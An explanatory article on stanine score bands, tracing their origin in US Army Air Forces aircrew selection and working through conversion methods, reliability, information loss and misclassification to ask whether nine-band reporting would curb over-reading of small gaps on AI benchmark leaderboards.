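# Reporting AI evaluation scores in nine bands: whether stanines stop people reading too much into small differences

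## How a test score becomes one of nine bands

A stanine, short for "standard nine", is a whole number from 1 to 9 that shows where a test score falls among the scores of a reference group. Psychologists in the US Army Air Forces used stanines during the Second World War to sort aircrew candidates. One of them, Robert L. Thorndike, later argued that a scale with only nine values makes people less inclined to interpret small differences. Schools in several countries still report results in stanines.

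The argument might also apply to artificial intelligence. Researchers score AI models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, and publish the results on leaderboards, which are public tables that rank the models by score. Leaderboards often show scores to a tenth of a percentage point, and readers can easily assume that the higher-ranked model is better.

### A gap of one point

Suppose model A answers 780 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions correctly and model B answers 770, so the leaderboard shows 78% and 77%. A did better on these questions, but it is less certain that A is better at questions of this kind, because another 1,000 of them would have given both models slightly different scores.

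The standard error measures that uncertainty. It is the typical distance between an observed score and the average score over many equivalent tests. For a model that answers a share p of n questions correctly, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 1.3 percentage points for A and about the same for B. The gap between them also has a standard error. If the two scores were independent, it would be the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, or 1.9 points. The observed gap of one point is about half of that.

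A fairer calculation uses the fact that both models answered the same questions. Models tend to agree on which questions are hard, so *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends working from the difference on each question, which usually shrinks the standard error without further testing. Suppose A alone was right on 92 questions, B alone was right on 82, and they were both right or both wrong on the other 826. The standard error of the gap is now 1.3 points, and a 95% confidence interval runs from B being 1.6 points better to A being 3.6 points better. Dividing the gap by its standard error gives a z-score of 0.76. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out that even a z-score beyond 1 is very weak evidence, since two equally good models would produce one 32% of the time. The conventional threshold is 1.96, and with this pattern of agreement, a one-point gap would reach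 it only if the benchmark had about 6,700 questions.

Leaderboards that print bare averages leave all this out and, in the words of *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025), "treat all observed score differences as meaningful". Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed a public comparison of nine language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. Three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking were not statistically significant after a correction for the 36 possible pairwise comparisons, so it would have been a mistake to trust every gap. It would also have been a mistake to ignore them all, because the data supported the other five.

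### Spread, error and reliability

Unlike the calculation for A and B, stanines depend on other models' scores. They use the standard deviation, which measures how widely a group's scores spread around their mean. Three models that score 64, 70 and 76 have a mean of 70. The squared distances from the mean are 36, 0 and 36, which add up to 72. Dividing by one less than the number of scores gives 36, and the square root of that is the standard deviation, 6 points.

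Psychologists use z for a score's distance from the group mean in standard deviations, so the model at 76 has a z of +1. Statisticians also use z for a gap divided by its standard error. A standard deviation describes how much the members of a group differ, while a standard error describes how far one can trust a single score. Doubling the number of questions shrinks the standard error but doesn't change the real differences between the models. From here on, z means distance from the group mean in standard deviations.

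Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from real differences rather than measurement error, on a scale from 0 to 1. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so a group whose scores have a standard deviation of 20 has a variance of 400. If 360 of that comes from real differences, the reliability is 0.9. The remaining 40 is error, and its square root, 6.3 points, is the typical error in one person's score. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), which is about language models that act as graders, interprets reliability in the same way and follows the psychometric convention that anything above 0.7 is acceptable, although 30% of the variance is still error at 0.7.

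A benchmark's reliability depends on which models it compares. If the error variation stays at 40 but the real differences within a group of strong models contribute only 24, reliability drops to 24/64, or 0.375, even though the questions are the same. This matters for leaderboards because readers care most about the top few rows, where the models may be close together.

*Signal and Noise* (2025), a study of 375 language models on 30 benchmarks, uses a signal-to-noise ratio that loosely resembles a reliability coefficient. Signal is a benchmark's ability to separate better models from worse ones, and noise is the random movement of a score from one training step to the next. Benchmarks with a higher ratio were more reliable for making decisions from small experiments. The ratio differs from a reliability coefficient because its noise comes from training rather than from the choice of questions.

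### The norm group

To assign stanines, someone must first choose a norm group, the set of test-takers or AI models against which each score is compared. A pupil with 20 answers right out of 30 is near the top of a class that averages 15 but near the bottom of one that averages 25. In *Scaling*, a teaching module on score scales, Tong and Kolen (2010) write that the choice of norm group "strongly influences the meaning" of the resulting scores.

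Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, lists the usual reference groups, including nationally representative samples, local groups, everyone who takes the test in a given period, and "convenience norms", which are based on whoever was available when the developers built the test. The models on a leaderboard most resemble the last of these, because nobody sampled them from any population.

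Even a carefully drawn norm group goes out of date. The New Zealand Council for Educational Research (NZCER) warns teachers who test pupils at the start of the year and again in the final term not to look up both results in the start-of-year table. The second set of stanines will be misleadingly high, because the table compares pupils who have had most of a school year to learn with children who had only just begun it.

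### Nine bands by percentage

The usual conversion ranks the norm group's scores from lowest to highest. The lowest 4% go in band 1, the next 7% in band 2 and the next 12% in band 3, while bands 4 to 9 contain 17, 20, 17, 12, 7 and 4%. The raw scores at the boundaries between bands then form a table for converting the scores of anyone who takes the test later.

| Stanine | Share of norm group | Running total | Position on a normal curve (z) |
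|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4% | below −1.75 |
| 2 | 7% | 11% | −1.75 to −1.25 |
| 3 | 12% | 23% | −1.25 to −0.75 |
| 4 | 17% | 40% | −0.75 to −0.25 |
| 5 | 20% | 60% | −0.25 to +0.25 |
| 6 | 17% | 77% | +0.25 to +0.75 |
| 7 | 12% | 89% | +0.75 to +1.25 |
| 8 | 7% | 96% | +1.25 to +1.75 |
| 9 | 4% | 100% | above +1.75 |

The percentages come from the normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve that many test scores roughly follow. Thorndike (1947), in *Problems and Techniques*, described the wartime scale as running from 1 to 9, with 5 as the average and each unit covering half a standard deviation. A band of that width centred on the mean of a normal curve contains 19.74% of the area. Moving outwards, the bands on each side contain 17.47%, 12.10%, 6.56% and 4.01%. Rounded to whole numbers, these are the shares in the table. Weisstein, in *Stanine*, an entry in the online encyclopedia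 MathWorld, notes that the percentages and the z cuts match only under an exact normal distribution.

Bands 1 and 9 have no outer limit, because a normal curve has none. If all nine bands had equal width, they would stop at 2.25 standard deviations on each side of the mean and leave about 1.2% of people off the scale at each end. Leaving the end bands open gives everyone a stanine, but it also means that a score 1.8 standard deviations above the mean and a score 4 above it both become a 9.

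### Nine bands by distance

The bands can also be set by distance from the mean instead of by rank. The eight cuts then fall at ±0.25, ±0.75, ±1.25 and ±1.75 standard deviations from the norm group's mean. Oosterhuis, van der Ark and Sijtsma (2017) use this method in *Standard Errors and Confidence Intervals of Norm Statistics*. A single score's band is twice its z-score plus 5, rounded to the nearest whole number, with anything below 1 becoming 1 and anything above 9 becoming 9.

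The literature does not clearly separate the two methods. Tong and Kolen list stanines among "normalized" scores, which a developer has converted to a bell shape using ranks. Oosterhuis and colleagues also call stanines normalized in their introduction, but then give a formula that does not normalize them. The inconsistency is harmless for bell-shaped scores, because both methods put nearly everyone in the same band, but it matters when scores are skewed, with a long tail on one side. Oosterhuis and colleagues point out that skew is common. A test that is too hard bunches people at the bottom and leaves a tail of high scores, and a test that is too easy does the reverse.

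### Twenty-five scores, converted both ways

The table gives invented results for 25 people on a hard test of 100 questions. The mean is 32 and the standard deviation is 20. Using the formula from Oosterhuis and colleagues, the percentile rank of a score is the percentage of the group below it plus half the percentage exactly at it.

| Correct answers | Percentile rank | Stanine by percentage | z | Stanine by distance |
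|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 1 | −1.00 | 3 |
| 14 | 6 | 2 | −0.90 | 3 |
| 15 | 10 | 2 | −0.85 | 3 |
| 16 | 14 | 3 | −0.80 | 3 |
| 17 | 18 | 3 | −0.75 | 4 |
| 18 | 22 | 3 | −0.70 | 4 |
| 19 | 26 | 4 | −0.65 | 4 |
| 20 | 30 | 4 | −0.60 | 4 |
| 21 | 34 | 4 | −0.55 | 4 |
| 22 | 38 | 4 | −0.50 | 4 |
| 23 | 42 | 5 | −0.45 | 4 |
| 24 | 46 | 5 | −0.40 | 4 |
| 25 | 50 | 5 | −0.35 | 4 |
| 26 | 54 | 5 | −0.30 | 4 |
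| 28 | 58 | 5 | −0.20 | 5 |
| 31 | 62 | 6 | −0.05 | 5 |
| 32 | 66 | 6 | 0.00 | 5 |
| 34 | 70 | 6 | +0.10 | 5 |
| 36 | 74 | 6 | +0.20 | 5 |
| 40 | 78 | 7 | +0.40 | 6 |
| 46 | 82 | 7 | +0.70 | 6 |
| 52 | 86 | 7 | +1.00 | 7 |
| 61 | 90 | 8 | +1.45 | 8 |
| 74 | 94 | 8 | +2.10 | 9 |
| 94 | 98 | 9 | +3.10 | 9 |

For example, the person with 46 correct answers scored higher than 20 people, or 80% of the group. Adding half of this person's own 4% gives a percentile rank of 82. That lies between 77 and 89, so the stanine by percentage is 7. By distance, 46 is 14 points above the mean, or 0.70 standard deviations. Doubling 0.70 and adding 5 gives 6.4, which rounds to a stanine of 6. The score of 17 falls exactly on a cut, and the table uses the common practice of rounding up.

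The methods disagree on 16 of the 25 people. By percentage, bands 1 to 9 hold 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 people, as they must in a group of this size without ties. By distance, bands 1 and 2 are empty and band 4 holds ten people. Nobody could have landed in band 1, because its upper limit is minus 3 correct answers. Moses explains that a linear conversion, which only shifts and stretches the scale, keeps the skew of the raw scores, whereas a conversion through percentile ranks can produce something close to a normal distribution whatever the shape of the raw scores.

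Both methods are valid, but they distort different things. Ranking by percentage puts 22 and 23 correct answers in different bands because many scores are crowded there, but it puts 40 and 52 in the same band. Measuring by distance preserves the size of the gaps in the middle of the scale, but it gives both 74 and 94 a 9 because the top band has no upper limit. Anyone who publishes stanines for skewed scores should say which method they used.

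The exact definition of a percentile rank matters in a group this small, because each of the 25 people is 4% of it. The New Zealand education site Te Kete Ipurangi's *Percentages, percentiles, and stanines* counts only the people below a score, while a testing glossary from the University of Minnesota counts those at or below it. The top scorer in the table has a percentile rank of 96 on the New Zealand definition, 100 on the Minnesota one and 98 on the halfway formula. Switching to "at or below" would also move the person with 15 correct answers from band 2 to band 3. Ties can also change a person's band. If the person with 40 had scored 36 instead, two people would share a percentile rank of 76 and both would be in band 6.

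### Stens and percentile ranks

The sten, or "standard ten", is similar to the stanine but has ten bands. The inner eight are again half a standard deviation wide, but the mean is 5.5, so there is no middle band and an average score falls on the border between 5 and 6. In the list above, the people with 31 and 34 correct answers both get a stanine of 5 by distance, but they would get stens of 5 and 6.

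Percentile ranks run from 1 to 99 and keep much more detail than stanines, but their steps are unequal. On a normal curve, going from the 50th to the 60th percentile takes a quarter of a standard deviation, and going from the 89th to the 99th takes more than four times as much. A stanine assigned by percentage is a percentile rank with most of the detail removed. SUNY Cortland's *Stanine Scores*, a note for teachers, describes each stanine as "a wide band of raw scores and percentile ranks".

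### What a stanine measures

A stanine shows where a person ranks in a group, not how much of the material they have mastered. The person in the table who answered 31 of 100 questions correctly has a stanine of 6 by percentage, one band above the middle. On an easy test, someone could answer 90% of the questions correctly and be in band 3.

A person's band also depends on who else is in the norm group. If the group were only the ten highest scorers in the table, the person with 46 correct answers would have five people below and four above, for a percentile rank of 55, and would fall from band 7 to band 5 with the same answers. For the same reason, a stanine shows progress poorly. A pupil who learns at the same pace as everyone else can stay in band 5 for years. NZCER's *Use of stanines in the STAR Reading Test* advises teachers to monitor progress with scale scores, which do not depend on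 a particular year group.

A stanine doesn't show measurement error either, though the word "band" may suggest that it does. Some score reports print an error band, which the University of Minnesota glossary describes as a shaded area around a percentile rank that extends one or more standard errors to each side. That band is wider when the test is less precise, whereas the width of a stanine depends on the spread of the norm group. The earlier score of 31% has a standard error of 4.6 points on a test of 100 questions and would have one of about half a point on a test of 10,000, but with the same cuts the stanine is 6 in both cases.

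The cuts are uncertain as well, because they are estimated from a sample of people. Oosterhuis and colleagues show how this sampling error adds to measurement error, using a test of social skills in young children. A raw score below 59, the 5th percentile, indicates a significant deficit. In their example, a boy called Harry scores 61. Allowing for measurement error, his true score probably lies between 58.2 and 63.8, so it could be on either side of the cut. Another boy, Oliver, scores 56, and his range of 53.2 to 58.8 is entirely below the cut. But the developers estimated the 5th percentile from a limited norm sample, and allowing for error in that estimate puts Oliver's result in doubt too. A stanine scale has eight such cuts, and the digit alone does not show how close the score was to one of them.

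## Why psychologists adopted nine bands

In 1941 the US Army's air arm began to train far more aircrew, and its old selection process could not keep up. Applicants had needed two years of college, a medical examination and an interview with a flight surgeon. Flanagan (1948), in *The Aviation Psychology Program in the Army Air Forces*, recalls that there were too few trained surgeons to do the interviews. John Flanagan directed the programme that developed tests to replace the old requirements, and Thorndike worked in it. More than 600,000 men took its classification tests during the war.

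### Three digits for each man

A candidate spent about eight hours on roughly 14 written tests and 6 tests on apparatus, which measured abilities such as coordination and speed of reaction. The psychologists combined his results into a weighted average for each of three jobs: pilot, navigator and bombardier. They needed separate averages because mathematics tests, for example, predicted success in navigator training but were useless for choosing pilots. They then converted each average to a stanine, so each candidate received three single-digit scores.

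According to *The Classification Program* (DuBois, 1947), testing began in February 1942, and a plan issued that May set the percentage of men who should fall in each band. In practice, the programme used both conversion methods described earlier. Two of its three testing units divided the ranked scores by percentage, while the third, in San Antonio, at first set its bands by distance from the mean. San Antonio later switched to percentages so that all three would match.

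Separate stanines for each job let the Army put men where they were likely to do best, and Flanagan calculates how much this could raise the average stanine. Suppose two jobs need equal numbers of men and call for unrelated aptitudes. Assigning men at random gives an average stanine of 5.00 in each job. Giving each man the job for which his stanine is higher raises the average to 6.13, or to 6.69 with three such jobs. The real gain was smaller because the aptitudes overlapped, and officers also considered what each man wanted to do. One cadet in Flanagan's examples had a navigator stanine of 8 and a pilot stanine of 3. He preferred navigation and graduated from navigator training.

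At first a low stanine kept nobody out of training, but in July 1942 the programme set a minimum of 5 for navigators. From October 1944 a man needed at least a 7 for any of the three jobs, so a difference of one band could determine whether he trained as a pilot or served as a gunner or mechanic.

### Failure rates by band

In 1947 the programme presented its main results in *Stanines*, an Army Air Forces booklet of charts. A man with a pilot stanine of 9 had a 4% chance of failing primary training, the first stage of learning to fly, compared with 77% for a man with a stanine of 1. Failing meant leaving because he flew badly, was afraid or asked to go. The chart with these figures covers classes 43-F to 45-H, which according to Flanagan contained more than 185,000 men.

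The contrast between 4 and 77 probably exaggerates how much the score alone could predict. Most of the men in the lowest bands started training early in 1943, before the minimum scores rose, when the flying schools were failing far more men of all kinds. DuBois gives an overall failure rate of about 38% for class 43-H, compared with 12% for some classes a year later. The rate fell partly because of administrative decisions about how many pilots the service needed. The chart therefore compares low scorers who mostly trained when failure rates were high with high scorers from the whole war.

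A single class avoids that problem. Thorndike reproduces the chart for class 44-E, in which 1,243 of 10,161 men failed, or 12.2%.

| Pilot stanine, class 44-E | Share who failed primary training |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 (37 men) | 43.2% |
| 3 | 34.3% |
| 4 | 21.0% |
| 5 | 14.3% |
| 6 | 9.1% |

The failure rate fell with every step up the scale. Bands 5 and 6 each contained about 2,000 men, so the gap of 5.2 percentage points between their failure rates has a standard error of about 1 point and is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the gap is of little use for comparing two individuals, because about 86% of the men in band 5 and 91% of those in band 6 passed. The correlation between stanine and passing was 0.44, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It rises to 0.51 after a correction for the low scorers the Army had already turned away.

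The failure rate for the same band could also differ greatly between classes. About 40% of the men with a stanine of 5 failed in class 43-I, nearly three times the rate in 44-E. A stanine was a good guide to how a man would do compared with his classmates, but estimating his chance of failing also required knowing how strict the schools were at the time.

Until September 1944, the pilot stanine combined test scores with a bonus for flying experience. A man who had already flown solo got two extra points, or three if he had also logged at least 30 hours. The programme dropped the bonus once newer tests covered the same knowledge and the bonus no longer improved the predictions.

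The psychologists knew that minimum scores made their results harder to interpret, because they seldom saw how men below the minimum did in training. So from late 1943 they sent about 1,000 men into pilot training regardless of their scores, mixed in with the ordinary cadets. Men with low stanines again did badly. Cadets from the military academy at West Point provided another check, because any of them who passed the medical examination could choose to learn to fly. In the class that trained in 1945, 30.2% failed primary training, compared with 21.7% of those with a stanine of 6 or more.

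The evidence that stanines predicted performance in combat was much weaker. Teams of psychologists went to Europe and the Pacific to compare stanines with bombing errors, victories, promotions and other measures of performance. The Army Air Forces reported that the relationships were small and blamed the difficulty of measuring performance in battle, where the weather, the enemy and the rest of the crew all affected the result. That may be right, but the stanine's value for predicting combat performance is still largely unproven, because the failure rates are evidence only that it predicted results in training.

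### Reasons for the number nine

In his 1947 volume, Thorndike discussed how to present these results to people without statistical training. Officers who had to decide whether to continue or expand the programme grew impatient with reports full of correlation coefficients, so the psychologists gave them bar charts, with one bar for each stanine showing how many men had failed. Thorndike wrote that scores from 1 to 9 were "in very convenient form for preparation of bar charts". Administrators also wanted to know how many more men they would have to recruit if they raised the minimum score. Thorndike saw that the charts did not show this, and the programme prepared separate tables for it.

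This argument about communication differs from the one for which Thorndike later became known. The bar charts were meant to make the differences between bands vivid, and he praised them as a "dramatic presentation" of the men's different chances. The two pages on the subject do not mention single digits or any danger of reading too much into small differences.

Flanagan says the programme converted its weighted averages to nine points "to simplify the interpretation and use" of them, and coined the word "stanine" as a name for the result. Elsewhere he explains that a forecaster would ideally calculate the chance of success for every combination of test scores, age, education and so on, but there are far too many. The practical solution is to sort people into a fairly small number of groups, so that the chances are similar within each group and differ as much as possible between groups.

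Neither explanation requires exactly nine bands, since a chart with seven or eleven would also have been readable. Nine was practical because a scale that starts at 1 cannot go higher without a second digit. Extra digits meant more work in the 1940s, when clerks recorded every score on punched cards, which machines then sorted and counted. Flanagan writes that single-digit scores brought "a very important saving in reporting, punching, tabulating, and statistical analysis".

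DuBois reports that on 1 April 1945 the programme began converting the score on each test, not only the final averages, to a digit from 1 to 9. All of a man's test scores and stanines then fitted on one card, with room for his training record. DuBois regretted that the programme had not done this sooner.

Saving clerical work is the only one of these reasons that favours nine over other small numbers. The final averages had been on a nine-point scale since 1942, but the most detailed account of the saving concerns a change made three years later. That account shows that the psychologists came to value single digits, which makes the same motive plausible for 1942 but does not prove it. Flanagan and DuBois do not mention small differences in the passages where they explain the scale.

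### Thorndike's later argument

In his 1982 textbook *Applied Psychometrics*, published 35 years after his wartime volume, Thorndike writes that stanines "reduce the tendency to try to interpret small score differences" (p. 131). This quotation comes from a secondary citation. The SUNY Cortland note for teachers makes a milder claim, that stanines encourage parents and teachers to think about results "in more general terms" than percentile ranks do.

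The wartime explanations were about charts, forecasts and cards, so the later argument looks more like a benefit that psychologists noticed afterwards than the reason they chose the scale. A scale designed to save space on a card could still make people more careful. But the wartime success of stanines is not evidence that it did, because the programme measured whether the scores predicted training results, not what readers concluded from them.

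The argument depends on four premises:

- Small differences in score are mostly measurement error.
- Readers treat the differences they can see as real.
- Hiding small differences stops readers from drawing that conclusion.
- Little of value is lost when the differences are hidden.

Each could be true of one test and false of another, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

**Small differences are mostly error.** Researchers can check this by testing the same people twice and seeing how often those with similar scores change places. DuBois reports a study of men who retook the wartime battery soon after their first attempt. The correlation between their two scores was 0.91 for navigators and 0.82 for bomber pilots, who by then had their own scale. If we take 0.82 as the reliability, one man's bomber-pilot score has a standard error of 2 × √(1 − 0.82), or about 0.85 of a stanine, and the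 difference between two men's scores has a standard error of 1.2 stanines.

The premise holds on that test because an inner band is only one stanine wide, so every difference hidden inside it was smaller than one standard error. But a gap of one whole stanine was also smaller than one standard error, and the nine-band scale still shows that gap. The premise would fail altogether on a long enough test, because the standard error shrinks as the test gets longer while the bands stay the same width.

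**Readers treat visible differences as real.** The wartime programme ran no experiment that showed people pairs of scores too close to separate and asked which candidate was better and how confident they were. But its rules show that the psychologists worried about how readers would use the scores. From August 1942 they withheld a cadet's low score from his first flying instructors. DuBois explains that an instructor who knew the score might fail the cadet because of it, which would make the test look more accurate than it was.

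Some officers made the opposite mistake and dismissed a large difference. At three classification centres, boards interviewed men with pilot stanines of 1 or 2 and picked out 420 who seemed promising despite their scores. Slightly less than a third of them completed elementary flying training, and as a group they did worse than men with a stanine of 3. Any test of whether stanines stop people reading too much into small differences should therefore also check whether people miss real ones, because a scale that makes people more cautious about scores may reduce over-interpretation but cause more missed differences.

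**Hiding small differences stops readers from drawing conclusions from them.** The obvious way to test this is to give one group of readers the exact scores and another group the bands for the same results, then compare their conclusions. Readers who see two 6s have no visible reason to prefer either candidate, but a 6 and a 7 give them one, even if the underlying scores are almost identical and fall on either side of the boundary between the bands.

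The Army's minimum stanine of 7 relied on such a gap, and Thorndike describes a rule of thumb for choosing between jobs based on the difference between a man's stanines. Officers had good reason to set a cutoff, because they had more candidates than places. Still, the example makes it doubtful that coarse scores alone keep people from acting on small differences, since a small difference within a band disappears but one that crosses a boundary becomes a whole band.

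**Little of value is lost.** This is the only premise the programme tested directly. Before the programme switched to single-digit scores in April 1945, psychologists at its Fort Worth headquarters compared them with the existing two-digit scores. In large samples of men, both versions had the same correlations with success in training and with the other tests, and DuBois calls the loss of precision "negligible".

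That result is good evidence for the psychologists' own use of the bands, which was to study thousands of men at a time and combine about 20 scores into a forecast. Rounding errors tend to cancel out in such work, but they may not when someone compares two candidates on a single score. Working out how much detail nine bands discard in that case takes a separate calculation.

The Fort Worth comparison was possible only because the psychologists knew who had later passed and failed. An officer could use the same records to look up how many men with a 5 had failed in recent classes, which gave each band a practical meaning. Most AI benchmarks have no such agreed outcome, so a buyer could not learn from a model's stanine how often it fails at a given job. Someone would first have to record how the models perform in actual use to find out whether the exact score predicts that failure rate better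 than the band does.

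## What nine bands discard and how often they misclassify

The psychologists at Fort Worth found that single-digit scores predicted training results as well as two-digit ones. The mathematics supports this finding for large groups, because stanines keep about 97% of the variance in normally distributed scores. Individual results are much less stable. On a test with a reliability of 0.90, fewer than half of the test-takers would get the same stanine again on an equivalent test.

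### The variance that disappears

Grouping normally distributed scores into stanines discards about 3% of their variance. Shaw, Huffman and Haviland (1987), in *Grouping Continuous Data in Discrete Intervals*, measured the share of variance kept by squaring the correlation between the exact scores and the grouped ones. A stanine is 1 plus the number of cuts that a score exceeds, and there are eight cuts. Each cut adds the height of the normal curve at that point to the covariance between the stanine and z, the exact score in standard deviations from the mean. The heights are 0.387 at ±0.25, 0.301 at ±0.75, 0.183 at ±1.25 and 0.086 at ±1.75, and all eight add up to 1.91. Stanines have a standard deviation of 1.94 and z has a standard deviation of 1, so the correlation is 1.91/1.94, or about 0.98, and its square is 0.97.

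A median split, which reports only whether a score is in the upper or lower half, discards far more information than nine bands do. Its single cut is at the mean, where the normal curve has a height of 0.399, and the resulting two-value score has a standard deviation of 0.5. Dividing the height by the standard deviation gives a correlation of 0.80 with the original score. The square of the correlation is 0.64, so the split discards 36% of the variance.

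Stanines discard very little precision for most people, because the inner bands are each only half a standard deviation wide. The two end bands contain 8% of people but account for about a third of the lost variance, because they have no outer limit.

The 3% loss matters more when the exact scores contain less error. If normally distributed scores have a reliability of 0.90, their stanines have a reliability of about 0.88. By the Spearman-Brown formula, which predicts how a test's reliability changes with its length, that is the same drop as removing a fifth of the questions. If the exact scores have a reliability of 0.98, the stanines' reliability is about 0.96, which is equivalent to removing half the questions. A laboratory that paid to run a long, precise benchmark and then published only stanines would waste much of its money.

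Cicchetti, Showalter and Tyrer's *The Effect of Number of Rating Scale Categories* supports coarse scales. They simulated pairs of raters judging 200 cases on scales with between 2 and 100 points, and ran each condition 10,000 times. Chance-corrected agreement between raters rose steeply up to seven points and hardly at all after that. In one typical condition it was 0.54 with seven points and 0.59 with a hundred. The true benefit of a hundred points may be even smaller, because the simulated raters gave identical ratings equally often on every scale, whereas real raters would seldom choose the same number out of a hundred. But the simulation concerns single judgements, such as a doctor's rating of a symptom. A benchmark score that averages a thousand answers can be precise enough to justify a much finer scale.

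The loss also differs when someone compares two results. Two random people from the norm group have a 14% chance of sharing a stanine, and if they share an inner band, their scores can be up to half a standard deviation apart. With a reliability of 0.90, the standard error of the difference between two people's scores is 0.45 standard deviations, so the largest gap within an inner band is only 1.1 standard errors, and ignoring it loses little useful information. With a reliability of 0.99, the same gap would be 3.5 standard errors, and treating the two people as equal would miss a difference between them.

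### How many points a test can support

By 1951 Flanagan, who had directed the wartime programme, was writing about score scales in general. Tong and Kolen quote his principle that the units should be those "most appropriate to express their accuracy of measurement". Moses gives the SAT, the American college admissions test, as an example of a scale that was too fine. Before 1970 it used every whole number from 200 to 800, and having 601 possible scores could lead people to read too much into small differences. Moses also warns that stanines can be too coarse, citing Flanagan among others.

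Two rules of thumb use the principle to set how many points a scale should have. The first comes from the Iowa Tests of Educational Development, whose developers built a scale in 1942 on which a score plus or minus one point gave an approximate 50% confidence interval for the person's true score. Tong and Kolen name only the test, not E. F. Lindquist, who led the Iowa testing programme. The second rule uses plus or minus three points for a 68% interval. Tong and Kolen attribute it to the psychologist Truman Kelley based on a 1987 personal communication from a colleague, William Angoff, so the evidence that it was Kelley's is thin.

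Both rules start from the standard error of a single score, which is σ√(1 − r), where σ is the standard deviation of the reported scores and r is the reliability. On a normal curve, half of all errors are smaller than 0.6745 standard errors. The Iowa rule makes that distance equal to one point:

0.6745 × σ × √(1 − r) = 1, so σ = 1/(0.6745 × √(1 − r))

With a reliability r of 0.91, √(1 − r) is 0.3 and σ is 4.94. Nearly everyone falls within three standard deviations of the mean, so the scale needs six times 4.94, or about 30 points. Under Kelley's rule, σ = 3/√(1 − r) = 10, so the scale needs 60 points.

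| Reliability | Points by the Iowa rule | Points by Kelley's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 12 | 24 |
| 0.75 | 18 | 36 |
| 0.90 | 28 | 57 |
| 0.95 | 40 | 80 |
| 0.99 | 89 | 180 |

Stanines have a standard deviation of about 2, which is the value the Iowa rule gives for a test with a reliability of 0.45. (The table shows 12 points at that reliability because it covers the full six standard deviations, whereas stanines put everyone beyond the outermost cuts into the end bands.) If one point either side of a score is to be a 68% interval instead, the reliability must be 0.75. No test could satisfy Kelley's rule with stanines, because three stanines are one and a half standard deviations and the standard error of a score cannot exceed one standard deviation. By these rules, nine bands suit a test of mediocre reliability, and a more reliable test should have a finer scale.

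In the earlier example, a model's score on a benchmark of 1,000 questions had a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. If the models on the leaderboard vary widely, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the reliability is 0.98 and the Iowa rule recommends 68 scale points. If the leaderboard lists only strong models, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the reliability is 0.58 and the rule recommends 14 scale points. One scale point is worth about 0.9 of a percentage point in both cases, because its size depends on the standard error and not on how widely the models vary.

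A stanine's width depends on which models are compared. In the mixed group, a band would be 5 percentage points wide, which would hide real differences. Among the strong models, it would be 1 point wide, so models A and B, which scored 78% and 77%, would usually be one stanine apart even though their gap was well within the margin of error.

The Iowa and Kelley rules don't prevent that kind of mistake either. They are based on the error in a single score, and the difference between two scores has a standard error about 1.4 times as large. Two people's scores must differ by at least five points on an Iowa scale, or nine on a Kelley scale, for the difference to be statistically significant. The scales preserve the information in the scores, but readers still have to know how big a gap to ignore.

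Testing companies follow the principle loosely. According to Kim, Moses and colleagues (2017), in *Scaling for the SAT Suite of Assessments*, the redesigned SAT of 2016 had 61 possible scores for a whole section, 31 for a single test such as reading, and 15 for subscores on narrow skills. Moses repeats the advice that a scale should have no more points than there are possible raw scores, or numbers of correct answers. The mathematics section had 58 questions, so 59 raw scores were possible, and its scale had two more points than the advice allows.

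*The SAT's Scoring System Is Gibberish* (Math with Bad Drawings, 2014) argued for reporting SAT scores in steps of 50 points instead of 10. A person's section score typically moves by 20 to 30 points on a retake through luck alone, so the difference between 510 and 520 means nothing. The designers of the 2016 mathematics scale aimed for a standard deviation of about 100, which would make a 50-point step about as wide as a stanine. If the standard error is 30 points, the reliability is 0.91, and the Iowa rule would give steps of about 20 points. By that standard, the criticism of 10-point steps was fair, but 50-point steps are too wide.

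### What happens at a boundary

Rounding to the nearest 50 would turn an exact score of 524 into 500 and one of 526 into 550. Two scores that differ by a tenth of a band's width fall on opposite sides of a cut only about one time in ten, but when they do, the difference looks like a whole band.

In *What are stanines?*, the Australian Council for Educational Research (ACER) gives teachers the example of a pupil who is at the 90th percentile one year and the 87th the next. The line between stanines 7 and 8 is at the 89th percentile, so the pupil drops a band. But the pupil's scale score, which can be compared from year to year, has risen from 122 to 128. A parent who saw only the stanines might well think the child had got worse.

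Measurement error also puts equally able people on different sides of a cut. David Rogosa, a statistician at Stanford, calculated its effect on percentile ranks in the Stanford 9, a widely used American school test. Education Week (1999) reported his finding that two ninth-graders who both truly belong at the 45th percentile have a 57% chance of scoring more than 10 percentile points apart. In fourth-grade reading the chance is 42%. Rogosa had chosen the longer and more reliable parts of the test. If the errors are normally distributed, his figures correspond to reliabilities of about 0.90 and 0.95.

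The two ninth-graders would get different stanines about 60% of the time, even though there is no real difference between them. This is still an improvement on percentile ranks, which would differ by at least a point almost every time.

The next table extends the calculation to everyone in the norm group. It shows the chance that someone who takes two equivalent tests gets the same stanine, or a nearby one, assuming normally distributed scores and errors of the same typical size for every person.

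| Reliability | Same stanine | Within one stanine | Two or more apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 29% | 72% | 28% |
| 0.90 | 43% | 90% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 54% | 97% | 3% |
| 0.99 | 78% | over 99% | under 1% |

With a reliability of 0.90, about four people in ten keep the same stanine on a retest, and nine in ten land within one band of it. Even at 0.99, which few school tests reach, more than one person in five changes bands.

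*On the Consistency of Individual Classification Using Short Scales* (Emons, Sijtsma and Meijer, 2007) describes how sorting by an imperfect score comes to resemble flipping a coin as a person's true score approaches the cut. With a single cut, this affects only people whose true scores are near it, but stanine cuts are so close together that on many tests everyone is near one. With a reliability of 0.90, a person whose true score is exactly on a cut has a 40% chance of getting the same stanine twice, and a person in the exact middle of band 5 has a 41% chance. Position within the band makes much difference only on a very precise test. With a reliability of 0.99, the chances are 50% and 98%.

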